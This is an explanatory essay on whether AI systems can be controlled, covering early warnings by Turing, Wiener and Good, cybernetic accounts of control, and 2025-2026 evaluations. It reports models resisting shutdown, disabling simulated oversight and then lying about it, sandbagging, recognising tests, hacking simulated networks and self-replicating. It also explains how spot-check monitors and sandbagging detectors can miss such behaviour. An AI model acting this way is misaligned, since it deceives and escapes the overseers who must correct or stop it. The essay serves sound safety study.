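# Whether current AI can be controlled, and how to tell when it surpasses human intelligence

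## Why are control and intelligence two separate questions?

People have control of an artificial intelligence (AI) system when they can set its goals, see what it does, correct it and stop it. Intelligence is how well the system performs cognitive tasks, from arithmetic to planning a research project, usually measured against human performance. A system can be more intelligent than its developers and remain under their control, while one that miscounts the objects in a photograph may still need oversight. Public debate tends to treat control and intelligence as one question. The reasons they are separate begin with the way developers build current systems.

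### How developers build a model and an agent

Conventional software follows instructions written by a programmer. Current AI is instead built around a model, which is a neural network made of layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a network that processes images. Its early layers come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The edge detectors form during training, without anyone programming them.

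To train a language model, developers first gather and clean an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. They give the network the start of a passage and have it predict what comes next. An algorithm compares each prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This stage, called pre-training, covers billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. To predict text well, the network has to learn grammar, facts and a good deal about how arguments and computer programs are structured. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document but is not yet a good assistant.

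In post-training, developers can show the model worked examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a scoring procedure rates it, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score sometimes reflects the preferences of human raters. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests. Much of the recent progress has come from post-training and from letting models write out long intermediate reasoning (a "chain of thought") before they answer.

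The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. Suppose the task is to fix a faulty program, and the score is the number of tests the program then passes. A trick that makes the tests pass without fixing the fault gets the same full score as a real repair. Unless somebody catches the trick, reinforcement learning will strengthen it just as it would the repair.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or email. A model by itself only turns an input into an output, so developers make an agent by wrapping a model in a harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and instructions (Bengio and colleagues call it scaffolding). The harness gives the model a goal and a list of available tools. If the model's output is a request to open a web page or run some code, the harness carries out the request, adds the result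 to the model's input and calls the model again. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or some limit stops it.

The loop affects control as well as ability. In a chat window, a bad answer stays on the screen until a person acts on it. An agent with the same weights may act on the answer itself, for example by sending an email, before anyone has seen it.

AI developers cannot calculate how a model will behave in the way an engineer can work out from a bridge's drawings roughly what load it will bear. They choose the layout of the network, the data and the scoring rule, but training sets the weights that produce the behaviour, and researchers still understand poorly how those weights work together. New abilities sometimes appear unpredictably. Developers therefore have to test a model to find out what it does, and the results can be misleading. Bengio and colleagues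 report that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be afterwards, and that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

### What the main terms mean

Someone testing a model may want to measure its capability, which is what it can do when it tries, or its propensity, which is what it tends to do. A model may be able to write a computer virus but have almost no propensity to write one. Misalignment is a propensity to act against the intentions of a system's developers, its users or society. A weak system can therefore be misaligned as easily as a powerful one, though it will do less damage.

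Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on which people and which tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Both terms suggest a single scale of intelligence with people at one point on it, but existing systems fit that scale badly. Researchers call their abilities jagged because they are far above human level in some areas and below it in others. In the evidence that Bengio and colleagues collected up to December 2025, leading models scored over 80% on a graduate-level science test but had trouble counting objects in an image, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long tasks.

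Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. An agent that ignores an instruction has misbehaved, perhaps badly, but if its operators then shut it down, this is not loss of control, because they kept the last element of control, the ability to stop it.

### Where control and intelligence come apart

A chess engine, a program that calculates chess moves, beats every human player, yet anyone with access to the computer can switch it off. Its skill at chess gives it no way to prevent this, because it only outputs moves, and no move affects the power supply.

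A computer worm is the reverse case. It is a short program that copies itself from one machine to another through a flaw in their software. It would fail any test of intelligence, but it can be very hard to get rid of because the copies sit on machines that belong to thousands of different owners, and any infected machine whose owner doesn't install the fix can keep infecting others.

An older example also separates the two questions. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener described checkers programs that improved by studying past games. Such a program gave numerical weights to factors like the pieces gained and their mobility, and periodically switched to the weighting most closely associated with winning. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the machines were markedly better than the people who had programmed them.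 He concluded that they had escaped their makers' "completely effective control". The loss of control was only partial, because the programmer could no longer foresee the machine's play but could still switch it off. Control has several parts, and people can lose one while keeping the others.

So high intelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to escape control. The two questions are still related, because the chess engine is safe partly due to its narrow abilities. A system with broad abilities may be good at things that affect whether it can be controlled, such as finding flaws in software or judging what its overseers will notice. A worm's programmer has to build in its means of spreading, whereas a sufficiently able agent could devise its own. Whether it would do so depends on its propensities, and whether it gets the chance depends on the harness and the people who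 run it.

### The warnings of Turing, Wiener and Good

In 1951, Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer, put forward both a separation and a link between control and intelligence. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes from two BBC radio broadcasts he made that year. In the 15 May broadcast, Turing supposed that a machine might think more intelligently than people do. He said people might still keep it subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but would feel greatly humbled as a species. In this scenario, people keep control of a machine that is more intelligent than they are. Turing thought the danger "remote but not astronomically remote", and expected it within the next millennium if it came at all.

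Turing went further in the other broadcast. He asked his listeners to assume, for the sake of argument, that intelligent machines were a real possibility. Once machines had started to think, he argued, they would probably soon surpass human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, then, we should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). Turing gave reasons why machines would become cleverer than people, but in the passage that Gonçalves quotes he did not explain why this would put them in charge, and his own remark about the power supply is an obvious objection.

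Writers disagree about how seriously Turing meant any of this. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* presents him as poking fun at the fear of machines out of control. Gonçalves agrees that Turing was being ironic, but reads the irony as satire with a serious target, the intellectuals who expected to keep their standing forever, and suggests that Turing believed in the possibilities he described. Gonçalves's reading fits the texts better, since Turing estimated when the danger might arrive, which he would hardly have needed to do for a joke.

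Wiener's answer to the objection about the power switch applies even to machines that are no more intelligent than people. Machines can outdo people at a task without surpassing them in intelligence, because they act faster and more precisely over a limited range of work. People may then not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has finished. A switch helps only if somebody knows when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel where his limbs are. With a machine that works faster than people can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

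Wiener concluded from this that if people cannot interfere effectively once a machine has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games whose rules for winning differ from what the country actually wants. The machine might find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices national survival. Wiener described this problem, in which a score stands in for the real goal, decades before anyone trained a language model by reinforcement learning. Most of his argument concerns machines that pursue a badly specified objective people gave them, although ABC News (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, summed up his warning as one about machines that would seek their own objectives.

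Wiener thought greater intelligence would make machines harder to control. He compared the machine to a slave whose owner wants him both clever enough to be useful and perfectly obedient, and held that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. This analogy is weaker than his argument from speed, because a slave has interests of his own from the start, and whether a trained model has anything comparable is an empirical question.

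I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, added the idea that machine intelligence might improve itself. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. Good's definition guarantees that the machine could design machines better than its human makers can, but it doesn't settle how fast or how far the process would go. Each improvement might be harder to find than the one before, or might have to wait for experiments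 and new hardware.

People often quote Good's conclusion that this machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make. Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that they usually leave off the end of the sentence, which adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is awkward because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, and would have to trust its advice before they could check it.

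Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He guessed that it would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, a guess that has held up well. Six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. He may have changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant and friend for some thirty years, told Barrat that he had.

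By the autumn of 2026 both questions had become practical ones. AI systems outperform people on many tests, and in 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Several systems have also acted outside their authorisation. During the summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had got past other organisations' digital security, although ABC News reports that some observers pointed out that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Experts disagree about what this means for control. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, but their evidence ends before those incidents. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within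 six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. There is no agreement about intelligence either. AGI remains loosely defined, and Bengio and colleagues find it plausible that progress up to 2030 could stall, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

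## What does it take for people to be in control of an AI system?

Each part of control, from setting a system's goals to stopping it, comes in degrees. A manager who glances at an agent's log once a month can see some of what it does but will miss almost all of it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of control that draws on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, which Wiener founded in the 1940s.

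Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided that the goals would not come about anyway. By this definition, people don't control the sunrise, because it happens anyway, and honest lottery players don't control the result, because they can win but not reliably. This is broader than control of an AI system, since the goals are people's own and can concern anything. Chin and colleagues chose this definition because they care more about what people can still do than about what AI systems do.

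They also distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to reach that goal. The entity can be a person, a company or a loose community of researchers. An AI agent is normally part of the system, but they also treat it as an entity if its behaviour is directed at goals of its own, without claiming that it is conscious. They say an entity in control needs goals that it can set and reset, a working control loop, enough variety in its responses, and subsystems whose goals fit its own.

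### An office agent and its changing goals

Suppose a small firm uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent can read and send email through the accounts address, and can edit and run the code of the firm's billing program. The firm is the entity, and its system consists of the agent, the billing program and the accounts manager who oversees them.

The firm has goals at several levels. To stay solvent, it needs good terms with its suppliers, and to keep those terms, it has to pay a certain invoice on Friday. On Wednesday the supplier delivers faulty goods, so the manager tells the agent to hold the payment, and the agent confirms the change. But a month earlier the agent wrote a script that pays all approved invoices every Friday. The new instruction doesn't change the script, so the system will still pay the invoice even though the manager has reset the agent's goal.

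Chin and colleagues describe other ways to fail this requirement. A deadlocked parliament cannot set goals, at least on the disputed matter. A company may keep setting goals it cannot reach, for instance because its AI tools have led it to overestimate what it can do.

### Watching, deciding and intervening

A control loop has three steps, which repeat until the system reaches its goal. The manager reads the agent's log (sensing), judges whether a payment is wrong (decision-making), and, if it is, blocks it or cuts off the agent's access (intervention). Then she checks what her action changed. Any step can fail while the others work. The log may leave out what the script does, the manager may be so overloaded that she approves everything, or her block may arrive after the bank has sent the money.

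Sensing is nearly always partial because nobody has time to read everything. Suppose the manager checks each of the agent's actions with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. She then misses any given action with probability 0.95, and misses all 10 actions in a sequence with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To reduce that to 5%, she would have to check about 26% of all actions.

The spot check is even less effective than these figures suggest, because they count checking any step in the sequence as catching the problem. If only one step reveals the problem, such as an email that changes a supplier's bank details, she misses it 95% of the time, however long the sequence is. The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot predict which actions she will check.

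To decide well, the manager also needs an accurate picture of the agent. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) examines how that picture and the rest of the loop can go wrong. It uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method safety engineers developed to find hazards in complex systems. The analyst names the losses to avoid, draws the control structure, looks for commands that could be unsafe and traces how each could arise.

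A command can be unsafe in four ways, as the manager's power to pause the agent shows. She may fail to pause it when she should. She may pause it needlessly, halfway through a change to the billing program, and leave the program broken. She may pause it an hour too late, or lift the pause before anyone has found the fault. Barrett and colleagues expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to avoid because an AI system can act much faster than its overseers, which also worried Wiener. Such errors often come from a mistaken belief about the agent. The manager may overrate it and give it work it cannot do, or underrate it and rely on safeguards meant for a weaker system. She may also fail to notice that its work has changed since the firm tested it.

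The method is useful because it can reveal hazards that arise without any part breaking. In the Friday payment, the agent obeyed its latest instruction and the script ran exactly as written, yet the money left the account. But there is still little evidence that STPA suits AI. Barrett and colleagues applied their framework to one invented case, in which an intelligence agency uses an agent to monitor chats for bomb threats. They considered only a simple arrangement with human controllers and did not compare STPA with other methods.

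### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A control loop can work perfectly and still be too weak, as when a heating system can't keep a house warm in a blizzard. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early cyberneticist, called the number of different states something can take its variety. Under his law of requisite variety (1956), a regulator can keep outcomes within bounds only if its responses are varied enough to match the disturbances it faces.

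Suppose 1,000 kinds of disturbance can affect the firm's payments, such as a duplicate invoice, a forged one or a wrong currency, and the manager has 10 possible responses. She chooses one response for each disturbance. Assume that different disturbances always lead to different outcomes if she gives them the same response. However well she chooses, at least one response must cover 100 or more disturbances, so at least 100 different outcomes remain possible. If only one outcome is acceptable, she needs at least 1,000 responses to be sure of getting it.

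The assumption about different outcomes is strong, and real responses often violate it. For example, a rule that returns every invoice without an order number handles hundreds of faults in the same way. The off switch is the extreme case, because cutting the agent's power stops it whatever it is doing. That one response is enough if the goal is to stop the agent, but people who want the agent to do work, such as paying suppliers, need finer responses than a switch.

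Chin and colleagues add that control depends on the variety a system actually uses (effective variety), which may be less than the variety it has available (intrinsic variety). Having enough staff to check every payment gives a firm little protection if its policy is to check only the large ones. Speed and volume also matter. A missile defence that can shoot down any single missile may fail against 1,000 at once, and a manager who can answer any one query from the agent may be unable to keep up when hundreds arrive in an hour.

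### Subsystems that pull the same way

The last requirement concerns goals inside the system. Chin and colleagues call two goals aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other, and misaligned if pursuing one puts the other at risk. Aligned goals need not be identical. A delivery driver's goal of earning wages can be aligned with the company's goal of growing, even if the driver has no interest in that growth, as long as the parcels arrive.

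A poor measure could cause the office agent's goal to drift from the firm's. If the firm scores the agent on how many invoices it closes each day, the agent may close disputed ones without settling them. Misalignment can also arise between two parts at the same level. If the firm adds a second agent to conserve cash, that agent may delay payments while the first speeds them up. Something similar happened on Amazon when two booksellers' simple pricing programs reacted to each other and drove the price of one book above $23 million.

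Alignment and variety can conflict. If the agent must ask permission for every step, it has little room to harm the firm, but it also can't answer a supplier's urgent email at midnight. Companies face the same trade-off with their employees and manage it with constraints and incentives. Constraints carry over to AI agents fairly directly, but it is less certain that incentives do. A dishonest employee fears losing a job and a salary, and it isn't clear that anything would deter an agent in the same way.

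### Deviation, bounded loss and strict loss

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) sorts failures of control into three degrees. A deviation does limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. The unwanted Friday payment would be a deviation, as was an incident in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought something its user had only asked it to find. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, with human extinction as the main example.

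The degrees depend on an event's severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both preventing the AI system from doing more and halting whatever it has already set off. Stix and colleagues took the threshold between deviation and bounded loss from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of $1 billion. They raised that figure to about $1.4 billion to account for inflation.

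Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to classify existing ideas of loss of control and found 40 relevant scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough for a cost estimate. Eight of the 12 were bounded and four, all extinctions, were strict. None was a deviation, and the cheapest would cost about $30 billion. The researchers infer that the term "loss of control" does not cover small events. This inference is weak. People who write scenarios about AI risk tend to pick dramatic ones, so small failures may be missing only because they make dull scenarios.

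The graph of the 12 scenarios has another limitation. Persistence was difficult to estimate, so Stix and colleagues used the same cost figure for both axes, which puts every scenario on a diagonal. But severity and persistence don't always rise together. An agent might wipe a hospital's records in a minute and then stop, causing severe harm even though it acted only briefly. A worm that only copies itself can persist for years and harm hardly anyone. Considering severity and persistence separately is a better guide than the graph, because people can lose the ability to stop a system long before the damage reaches $1.4 billion.

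### Limiting what a system can reach

Researchers disagree about which capabilities and propensities could lead to a loss of control, and at what level. Stix and colleagues therefore focus on three things outside the model that companies and governments can change now: deployment context, affordances, and permissions. The deployment context is the task and its setting, so transcribing old documents for an army is a different context from helping it select targets. Affordances are the means a system has of acting on the world, such as an internet connection. Permissions are what the system is allowed to do with those means.

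The firm could apply this to its office agent in an afternoon. The agent needs the accounts mailbox but not the directors' email. It can draft messages to suppliers, but a person sends any that mention bank details. It can edit a copy of the billing program, and somebody reviews the changes before they are used. The firm should also check the email and code permissions together, since one may widen the other. For example, if the billing code contains the password to the mail server, an agent that can read the code can reach everyone's mail.

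The firm has to build such limits into the software around the agent. If it only writes "do not send" in the instructions, the agent can still send, and whether it does depends on its propensities. Limits in the software also help with Ashby's problem, because they remove disturbances, so the manager needs fewer responses.

Tight permissions make an agent less useful, though, and Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to loosen them. They think more advanced systems might also persuade people to grant more access, or get around the limits. Society would then probably reach what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could obtain, enough capability and access to cause a bounded or strict loss of control. Either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could trigger that loss, so solving misalignment would not remove the danger.

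Stix and colleagues argue that most pathways from this state eventually end in loss of control. But we can infer little about how likely those pathways are from how many there are. A constant risk of 1% a year gives about a 63% chance of losing control within a century, whereas a risk that starts at 1% and halves every year never reaches 2% in total. The conclusion therefore depends on whether safeguards improve faster than the systems they restrain, which the paper does not establish.

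### Losing control suddenly or gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control slowly, whereas many accounts describe a sudden event in which a powerful, misaligned system breaks out of its developer's laboratory. As Chin and colleagues summarise it, incentives could lead the economy, culture and states to drift away from what people want, until people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. For instance, a government that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. It would have less reason if machines did most of the work.

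Dependence can produce the same effect in a single firm. Three years after introducing the agent, the firm has let its bookkeepers go and nobody remembers how to pay suppliers by hand. The off switch still works, but the manager who notices a worrying pattern delays using it because the firm would miss its payments. Barrett and colleagues list this reluctance among the causes of lost control, and note that it can also come from powerful investors or from managers who have staked their reputations on the system. On the playbook's axes, any failure is now more persistent, though the agent is no more capable or misaligned than before.

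AI can add to the disturbances people face while reducing their ability to respond. For example, courts may have to deal with large amounts of fake evidence made with AI just as lawyers lose skills by relying on it. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it.

A gradual decline in control may still end in a sudden failure. Nancy Leveson, the engineer whose work underlies STPA, found that organisations often let their controls decay after a long period without accidents, until one event exposes several weaknesses at once. Repairing only what failed in that event leaves the others in place. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a review of every change to the system. For example, a firm that paid its suppliers by hand for one day each quarter would soon find out if it had lost the ability to do so.

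Evidence about the gradual route is harder to get, since there may be no moment when anyone can say that control was lost. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because it was too uncertain, so their scenarios can't be used to judge whether the sudden route is more likely.

### Is every failure a loss of control?

Chin and colleagues' examples of lost control include a truck driver who forgot his glasses, and a chef and assistant who both salt the same dish. A natural objection is that a concept this broad covers every failure, and so gives no special reason to worry about AI.

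The definition is somewhat narrower than that, because it requires reliability, not perfection. If the firm wants the agent to pay 98 of every 100 invoices correctly and it manages 99, the one error is not a loss of control over payments. However, Chin and colleagues let whoever sets the goal decide what counts as reliable, so the firm could make the same error a loss of control by raising its target to 100.

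They reply that control is always relative to somebody and to a level of goals. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments. Its crew would have lost control of part of the ship but could probably still have reached New York. With five flooded, it sank. This is a good answer if people name the goal they mean. It works less well for the unqualified claim that somebody is "in control", which under Chin and colleagues' formal definition requires every goal to be plausible and every system to be adequate. Probably no company or government has ever met that standard.

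Naming the goal also doesn't show how serious a failure is, which regulators need to know. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues reject a literal reading of this definition, which would cover a coding agent that deletes a database against its instructions, because the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, with a significant effect on the European market. They worry that using the term for minor failures would make people sceptical of serious ones. But they concede that some deviations may be early signs of something worse, so regulators would be unwise to ignore them.

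The wide concept is better for finding out what went wrong. An engineer who asks why the Friday payment went out can check the four requirements and discover that the new goal never reached the script. To decide whether there is an emergency, people need to know whether anyone can still stop the system and what they would lose by stopping it. The firm's manager can stop the payments by deleting the script, if she knows it exists.

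## Which abilities would let an AI system escape control?

The Friday payment script can't hide from the manager or restore itself after she deletes it. An AI agent might be able to do both. Bengio and colleagues argue that a loss of control requires three things at once: the system has capabilities that could undermine control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it in an environment that gives it the opportunity.

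Suppose the office agent could break into the bank's computers. This ability would do harm only if the agent also had a tendency to use it and a chance to do so. If its tools reach only an offline copy of the billing program, it has no such chance. The danger also depends on how critical the connected systems are.

A harmful propensity can come from a person who instructs a system to undermine control, perhaps out of malice or a belief that AI systems should be free of restrictions. Misalignment is a more common worry. It can arise when a system is trained to maximise a score that poorly measures the real goal. In one experiment, feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, without making its answers more accurate. A model can also learn the wrong goal from its training examples, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. One team trained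 an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

### The seven abilities

Bengio and colleagues list seven abilities that could contribute to a loss of control, and say the list is incomplete. They define each one by a system's outputs and their effects, so "deception" doesn't imply that the system is conscious. The last column below applies each ability to the office agent.

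| Ability | What the system can do | What could happen in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Acting autonomously | Make and carry out plans, use tools and delegate tasks despite obstacles | The agent works for days without help, so the manager has fewer occasions to correct it |
| Deception | Systematically produce false beliefs in others, including about its own actions | The agent reports that it has held a payment when it has sent it |
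| Modelling other minds | Infer and predict people's beliefs, motives and reasoning | The agent predicts which payments the manager will check |
| Situational awareness | Use information about itself and its setting, such as whether a task is a test | The agent behaves well in the firm's trial and differently afterwards |
| Evading oversight | Get round or disable monitoring | The log stops recording some of the agent's actions |
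| Persuasion | Convince people to believe or do something | The manager gives the agent access to the directors' email |
| Self-replication | Create or maintain copies or variants of itself | A copy keeps running after the manager shuts down the original |

Researchers have seen simple forms of several of these abilities. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. A game-playing system told another player that it had been silent because it was on the phone with its girlfriend. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that models showed such abilities only in laboratories, where they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Later tests have made part of that judgement outdated, most clearly the part about acting autonomously.

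### Breaking into a simulated network

An agent that can break into other computers can change its own environment by gaining access that nobody gave it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to attack without human help. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with limited access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

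Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in April 2026. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

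Those networks were easy targets because they had no active defenders and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* lists 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168.

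Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that agents reliably fail on longer tasks and often cannot adapt to unexpected obstacles. That no longer holds for this kind of work, because the Astra models formed their own hypotheses, tested them and built tools as they went. However, the conditions were favourable, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was looking for them, and a mistake in the set-up let them start further inside the network than intended.

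### Copying itself to other machines

A system that copied itself to other people's machines would be hard to remove, like a computer worm. AISI tests for this ability with RepliBench, a set of 20 tasks. The tasks cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing the model on new machines and keeping access to those machines. In one task, the agent must pass a simulated identity check like those banks use.

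AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model's success rate was below 5% in early 2023, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%. The leading models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there.

RepliBench tests the parts of self-replication, not the whole sequence. AISI explains that a model that cannot do every part probably cannot replicate, but one that can do them all may still fail to put them together.

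Two teams tested the whole sequence in 2026. The first was Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes its experiment, in which agents tried to break into deliberately vulnerable machines and set up a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts and GPT-5 in none, but the newer Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% and GPT-5.4 in 33%. A successful copy could go on to attack the next machine.

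GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 copied the weights of Qwen, an open model that anyone can download, rather than their own. To copy itself, a model whose weights stay on its developer's servers would first have to get hold of them. A small version of Qwen doesn't have this problem and ran on a single specialised chip, so its 33% success rate at replicating is more worrying than it looks. Bengio and colleagues had listed identity checks at cloud companies as an obstacle to self-replication, but an agent that takes over somebody else's machine doesn't have to pass them.

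The second team, at Anthropic, studied self-replication on cheap household devices such as television boxes. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Such copies would spread slowly, doubling in number over a period of days. Even so, if they doubled every three days and nobody removed any, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month.

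Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, thinks the Palisade test exaggerates the danger. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he compares many test environments to "soft jelly" and points out that a company would notice 100 gigabytes crossing its network for each new copy. The Anthropic study's simplified tests also left out some security steps, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the further objection that the experiments did not show self-replication because the model directing them ran on other hardware.

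O'Reilly's point about size is convincing for large models on monitored networks. It is weaker for household devices, which are often poorly secured and rarely monitored. But only small models fit on those devices, and in October 2026 small models could not yet do the whole job reliably.

### Resisting shutdown

An agent could resist shutdown without any wish to live, because staying on makes almost any goal easier to achieve. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that an agent may have several goals, and that one of them, such as respect for what people want, may outweigh the advantage of staying on. We therefore can't use instrumental convergence to predict what an agent will do unless we know its goals and how much weight each has.

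Thorstad also examines the most thorough experiment on the question, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave 13 leading models a list of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to keep answering. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

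Thorstad doesn't think this shows that future systems would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake. The experiment used a single task in which nobody could be harmed, and most of the persistent resistance came from one model. A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also telling them how to shut themselves down.

The resistance also disappeared when the DeepMind team told the models that they had to shut down because a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped. A drive for self-preservation should have made the models resist more. They had more probably put the assigned task ahead of an ambiguous warning. That is less sinister, but it could still cause trouble for a manager who has to stop an agent in an emergency and has no time to word the order carefully.

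### Recognising a test and hiding an ability

All these tests assume that a model behaves in the test much as it would elsewhere. This assumption may not hold if the model can recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues reproduce passages from o3's reasoning during evaluations. In one, o3 wrote about whether the task might be a test, and whether it should do badly on purpose so that it would be deployed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. Researchers have only begun to study what causes it and whether developers can prevent it.

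A model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do so to avoid the restrictions that developers put on models that show dangerous abilities. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would restrict their deployment.

A low score is weaker evidence of safety if a model might hide its abilities. Suppose testers think a model is equally likely to have a dangerous ability or to lack it. A model without the ability scores low 95% of the time, and a model that has it and tries its best scores low 5% of the time. After a low score, the chance that the model has the ability is 5%. If a model with the ability would hide it 30% of the time, it would score low in about 34% of tests, and the chance that a low-scoring model has the ability would rise to about 26%, roughly five times as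 high. The test would still be worth running. But the possibility of hidden abilities also undermines the reasoning behind RepliBench, in which failure is the more informative result.

AISI has confirmed that models can sandbag subtly when prompted to, and has tried two ways of detecting it. Monitors read what a model writes, including its chain of thought, while probes look for signs of sandbagging in the network's internal activity. On small models, the probes worked well, but the monitors became less accurate as tasks grew harder. Both did worse on a larger model with a complex task, perhaps because deliberate errors look much like accidental ones.

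Nobody has yet caught a model sandbagging unprompted in a real evaluation. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests and found no reasoning about deliberately underperforming, although in a few cases models noticed they were being evaluated and acted differently. The search used an automated monitor that reads the chain of thought, so it would have missed a model that underperformed without writing down its reasons.

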